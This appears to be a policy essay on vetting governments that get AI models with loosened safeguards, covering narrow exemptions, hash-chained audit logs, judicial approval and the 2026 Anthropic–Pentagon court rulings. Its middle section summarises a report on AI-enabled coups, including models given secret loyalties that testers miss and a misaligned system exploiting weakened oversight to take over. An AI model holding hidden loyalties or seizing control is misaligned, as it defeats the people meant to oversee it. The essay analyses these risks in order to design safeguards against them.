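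The companies explain their criteria better than the government does. A penetration-testing firm can read which accreditations Anthropic accepts and prepare accordingly. A firm that wants to become a trusted partner has no comparable guidance from the government, and can't tell whether officials care about its security, its importance to the economy or its politics.

Neither companies nor governments give rejected customers much opportunity to appeal. Competition between companies partly makes up for this, since OpenAI may accept a customer that Anthropic has turned away. But if the same officials approve the partners of every leading developer, a customer rejected for one can't turn to another of them. A mistaken rejection then harms the customer more, so the case for a right of appeal is stronger than it is for a private programme.

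Companies and governments have different conflicts of interest. A company that earns money from each customer is tempted to approve too many. Officials do not have that incentive, but they might favour allies, punish critics or keep the best tools for their own agencies. If both had to approve each customer, the government could reject those a company had been too eager to accept. However, officials could still block deserving customers they disliked, and joint approval would not improve oversight of the agencies themselves.

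Joint approval also creates a risk that each side will rely on the other to vet the customer. A developer may assume that an organisation on an official list is safe, while officials assume that the developer has checked what the organisation's staff intend to do with the model. An assessor should ask for the record of who examined the customer's purpose, because a government search for foreign ties doesn't cover that question.

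## What vetting a state could consist of

Neither clearance-based access to Claude Gov nor the trusted partner programme requires anyone outside the executive branch to ask why an agency needs a model with fewer safeguards. A developer could ask, but many people object to a private company vetting an elected government. They are largely right about policy, since a developer is badly placed to decide which military or intelligence programmes deserve support. The developer has a better case for asking whether someone independent of the agency has approved the use, and whether anyone could work out what happened if it went wrong.

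### The case against vetting governments

Voters choose the people who run a democratic government and can remove them, but they can't remove the head of an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of this argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), not private companies, makes military decisions.

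Agencies also answer to courts, Congress and inspectors general, who investigate abuse inside each department. These bodies can demand documents and question officials under oath. A developer has no such powers, and it rarely sees the intelligence behind an agency's request.

Defending against weapons also requires knowing about them. A laboratory preparing an antidote to a nerve agent has to ask how the agent works, and people could die if the answer is delayed. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a complaint about such delays from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a forbidden use. Requiring such a call would be hard to justify during a missile attack.

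The most serious objection is that vetting would itself concentrate power. A few companies make the most capable models. If their executives could decide which lawful programmes go ahead, they would have a power over public policy that nobody gave them, and could use it to help a political party or protect their business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar point in February 2026, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers would never hold a veto over its decisions.

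But Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which weakens the charge. A refusal to sell works as a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. When the drug company Pfizer blocked sales of its products for executions in 2016, some states turned to other drugs and methods. A developer whose models are far ahead of its competitors' has more power than Pfizer had, so it needs a stronger reason to refuse.

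### The case for vetting them

The official checks sometimes fail. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them.

Secrecy makes failures harder to correct. From 2006 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under orders from a secret court, and some members of Congress knew about it. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law the government relied on did not authorise it.

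A programme can also be legal and still threaten the public. Amodei notes that US agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. An agency could truthfully tell a developer that this use was lawful.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

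The report describes three routes to a coup. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. AI developers could give their systems secret loyalties that testers fail to detect. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons development, planning or persuasion. An unguarded model on a classified network is most relevant to the last route, because few outsiders would know what the model could do or who was using it.

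The report recommends that developers write rules against helping with a coup into the documents that govern their models' behaviour and into government contracts, and that independent teams test whether the models follow them. It also recommends that developers share their strongest systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has sole access. Its recommendations for governments include setting rules for legitimate use, hiring technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive, and buying military AI from more than one supplier.

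Rules meant to prevent coups have to bind the most powerful users, but trusted-access schemes tend to loosen safeguards for people with high standing. The two are compatible if an exemption is narrow. A developer could lift the safeguards on virology for a government scientist and still train the model to refuse when an official asks for help defying the courts.

The report's argument is based on scenarios, and the coups it describes depend on AI that can do most of the work of officials and soldiers. In the online discussion of the report, participants debated how a human coup would affect the risk of AI systems seizing power. One argued that plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily keep it under human control at the same time, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. If so, a leader who removed human oversight from government AI would also be taking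 a personal risk.

The fear of giving private companies a veto is a good reason to stop developers from judging an agency's goals, but a much weaker reason to stop them from asking who authorised the work and who will read the logs, because public bodies still make those decisions.

### Legal authority, named users and narrow exemptions

An agency could start by having its lawyers name the law that permits its work, in a written statement for the developer's lawyers to read. This can work for secret projects, since Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and can therefore have staff who are allowed to read classified documents. The "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic requires much less, because an agency never has to say which law it is relying on.

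A statement of this kind shows only what the agency's own lawyers think. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials had disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed this. When the legality of the work is this unclear, the developer should ask for an opinion from lawyers in another department.

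The agency could also limit the exemption to a named mission and named users, as export licensing does. A company that needs a Commerce Department licence to ship sensitive equipment abroad has to state who will use the equipment and for what purpose. Other departments can review the application, and US officials visit some buyers before or after delivery. Under the Leahy Law, the United States vets foreign security forces unit by unit before giving them aid, so one unit can lose aid for serious human rights abuses while the rest of the army keeps it.

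Classified networks are well suited to such limits. The most sensitive government programmes each keep a list of the people admitted, so an agency could give unguarded access to the people on one list instead of everyone with a clearance. The developer would need the number of users, but not their names, and confirmation from someone outside the programme that all of them work on the mission.

Export officials have an advantage because the buyers they check are foreign, while an American agency would probably be inspected by its own government. Even so, export officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect buyers abroad. In 2022 the Commerce Department adopted a policy of restricting exports to companies whose governments prevent these checks. If a government similarly obstructed a developer's checks, the developer could withhold its next model, although the courts have made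 that riskier.

Biology is a closer comparison, because the US government inspects its own laboratories. Any laboratory that works with anthrax or other agents on a federal list has to register, even if the military runs it, and each person with access has to pass an FBI check. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps run the scheme, but Agriculture Department staff inspect the CDC's laboratories. Under a separate policy that took effect in 2015, institutions with federal funding needed a committee to review certain experiments for possible misuse. Such a committee looks at the purpose of the work, which a clearance does not cover.

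These inspections have missed serious problems. In 2015 the Pentagon found that a registered Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade while its staff believed it was dead.

The exemption should also cover only the field that the mission needs. The developer has to set this limit, and it can do so without a connection to the classified network, for example by delivering a model with the biology guards off and the cyber guards on. Whoever runs the servers might be able to remove the remaining guards, so an inspector would have to compare the installed software with the approved version.

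Narrow exemptions protect better against weapons work than against political abuse. Classifiers for biology and hacking would not stop an official from compiling a list of a leader's opponents, so preventing that depends on the model's refusals and on people reading the logs.

### Logs that the agency can't rewrite

A log of an agency's prompts is worth little if the people it might incriminate can edit it. One solution is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data in any way almost certainly changes the code. The system calculates the code for each log entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

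code for entry *n* = H(code for entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Every day the agency gives the latest hash from its conversation log to an inspector general or a court. If someone later alters or deletes an old entry, the recalculated hashes will no longer match the one held outside the agency. The conversations themselves can stay on the classified network until an inspector with the right clearance asks to read them.

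Claude Gov already has a basis for such a system. According to the California court, its monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. An inspector could read the highest-scoring conversations first. A hash chain can't reveal use that the system never logged, so the inspector would also have to compare the log with the servers' own count of answers.

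The main weakness is the inspector's dependence on the executive branch. The president can dismiss inspectors, and the defense secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though the secretary must explain the decision to Congress. A court would be harder to pressure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps of suspected spies, has judges and staff who are used to classified material. Congress would have to pass a law before that court could oversee AI logs.

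### Joint approval, published counts and expiry dates

The surveillance court is also a model for approval by more than one branch of government. Officials apply for a wiretap and a judge decides whether to allow it. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately, but has to apply to the court within seven days. A judge could not examine every prompt to an AI model, but could approve a mission, its rules and the group of people who may work on it.

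Congress is less suited to individual decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law, so a committee probably couldn't veto an exemption. It could still receive notice of one, just as presidents already have to notify Congress of covert operations. Joint approval also has limits. In the phone records programme, judges who heard only the government's side in secret accepted a mistaken reading of the law for years.

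Publishing the number of exemptions would help outsiders notice if the secret system was growing. The US already releases annual statistics on national security surveillance, and technology companies may report the secret demands they receive in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. An agency or developer could publish the number of exempted government users in each field in the same way. An enemy would learn little from these totals, but if the number rose from a few hundred to 50,000 in a year, Congress and reporters would have reason to ask why. However, the totals would not reveal even a very harmful project if only ten people worked on it.

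If an exemption has an expiry date, someone has to make the case for it again. A laboratory's registration to hold dangerous biological agents lasts three years at most, and a surveillance order against an American generally lasts up to 90 days. An agency that runs its own servers could ignore a date set in the software, so it would be better to tie the exemption to one version of the model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. They could review the exemption at the same time. An agency could keep running the old model, but newer ones would soon outperform it.

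### Can a developer withdraw an exemption from a state?

Anthropic has little practical power to withdraw an exemption on a government network. It gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. It also can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and its usage restrictions there are only contractual. Its main remaining option is to withhold the next version of the model.

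The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of what would follow. It was about forbidden uses (mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons), not classifier guards, but it tested whether a supplier can keep a restriction the government wants removed. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

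Anthropic refused, but Amodei offered to keep Claude available until the military had moved to another supplier. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California set aside the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that the law was aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Lin also ruled that officials had retaliated against the company for its criticism and had shown no sign of considering less intrusive measures. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

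On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law can apply even if the supplier has no bad motive. It relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over a military operation that had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

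Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had signalled this view at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him suggesting that even without a kill switch, the Pentagon could worry that the model was unpredictable.

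Neither court said a developer must keep supplying a government, so a developer can probably still refuse to provide an exempted model, or to renew an exemption when it ends. But under the September ruling, the Pentagon has a reason to exclude a supplier that keeps some control over a model's behaviour, such as the power to turn its safeguards back on. The exclusion can extend to contractors' use of the supplier's products in Pentagon work.

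Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, similarly argues that the decision turns a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to the rules that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. A supplier that trains a model to refuse help with a coup is building in a restriction, and a defense secretary could argue that the military can't predict when it will apply. The judges did not consider such a case. The Pentagon would still have to determine that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but courts tend to defer to the military on such questions.

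It is also unclear whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply an unguarded model, because Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use it.

The exclusion still stands, but the September ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably before the full court. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

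The California ruling doesn't remove it, because the two laws define the risk differently. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling too.

Until higher courts settle the matter, a developer would be safer if a public body held the power to withdraw the exemption. The contract could give that power to an inspector general or a judge, or set a date for the exemption to expire. Agreeing terms in advance gives only limited protection, though. The Pentagon used Claude Gov for almost a year with both of Anthropic's restrictions in the contract before it treated the restrictions as a security risk.

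### A biodefence laboratory applies

Suppose a civilian federal department runs a biodefence laboratory with 300 staff, all with security clearances. Twenty-four of them study how a modified bacterium might resist existing antibiotics, and they want to use Claude. If the Pentagon ran the laboratory, the exclusion would bar them from using it for this work at all.

On the commercial service, the laboratory would have to ask for an exemption because the biology safeguards would block much of its work. The CDC had a similar problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The California court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result, so an agency can get what it needs without a blanket exemption.

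Under the terms Anthropic published in February 2026, the laboratory would not have to apply if it used a classified network, assuming the service is still available to civilian agencies. The table compares those terms with the fuller set of checks.

| | February 2026 terms | Fuller checks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Anthropic asks for no statement | The laboratory names the law; lawyers in another department confirm that the project complies with the Biological Weapons Convention |
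| Users | Any of the 300 with network access | 24 named scientists |
| Guards lifted | All classifier guards | Biology guards only |
| Logs | The government keeps the risk scores | The inspector general holds the daily code and reads high-scoring conversations |
| Approval | Executive branch only | A judge approves the project and Congress receives notice |
| Publication | No count of users | Number of exempted government biologists, as a range |
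| End date | None | 12 months, or the next model if sooner |

Anthropic could already ask for the legal statement, the list of users, the narrower exemption, the count and the end date, although the laboratory could refuse and go to another supplier. An inspector general could probably hold the logs under existing powers. Requiring the judge's approval would take a new law.

The fuller checks cut the number of exempted users by 92%, but they would help most if someone in charge misused the laboratory. Suppose that in the seventh month the director orders six of the 24 scientists to make the bacterium spread more easily through the air, with no plan for a vaccine or treatment. Under the February terms, Anthropic would not see the prompts, and nothing in those terms would alert anyone else to them.

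Under the fuller checks, the new prompts should receive high risk scores. The inspector general could compare them with the approved mission and ask the judge to end the six scientists' access. If the president dismissed the inspector first, the work could continue until the exemption expired about five months later. The laboratory would then have to explain to the judge why the inspector's reports had stopped. Five months is long enough to do serious damage, so a judge might approve a project this dangerous for only 90 days at a time.

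The laboratory would also need a faster route for emergencies. If an unknown infection appeared on a Friday night, the head of the department could give the 24 scientists access at once and apply to the judge within seven days. The system would log their work from the first prompt, so the judge could review it even if the application failed.
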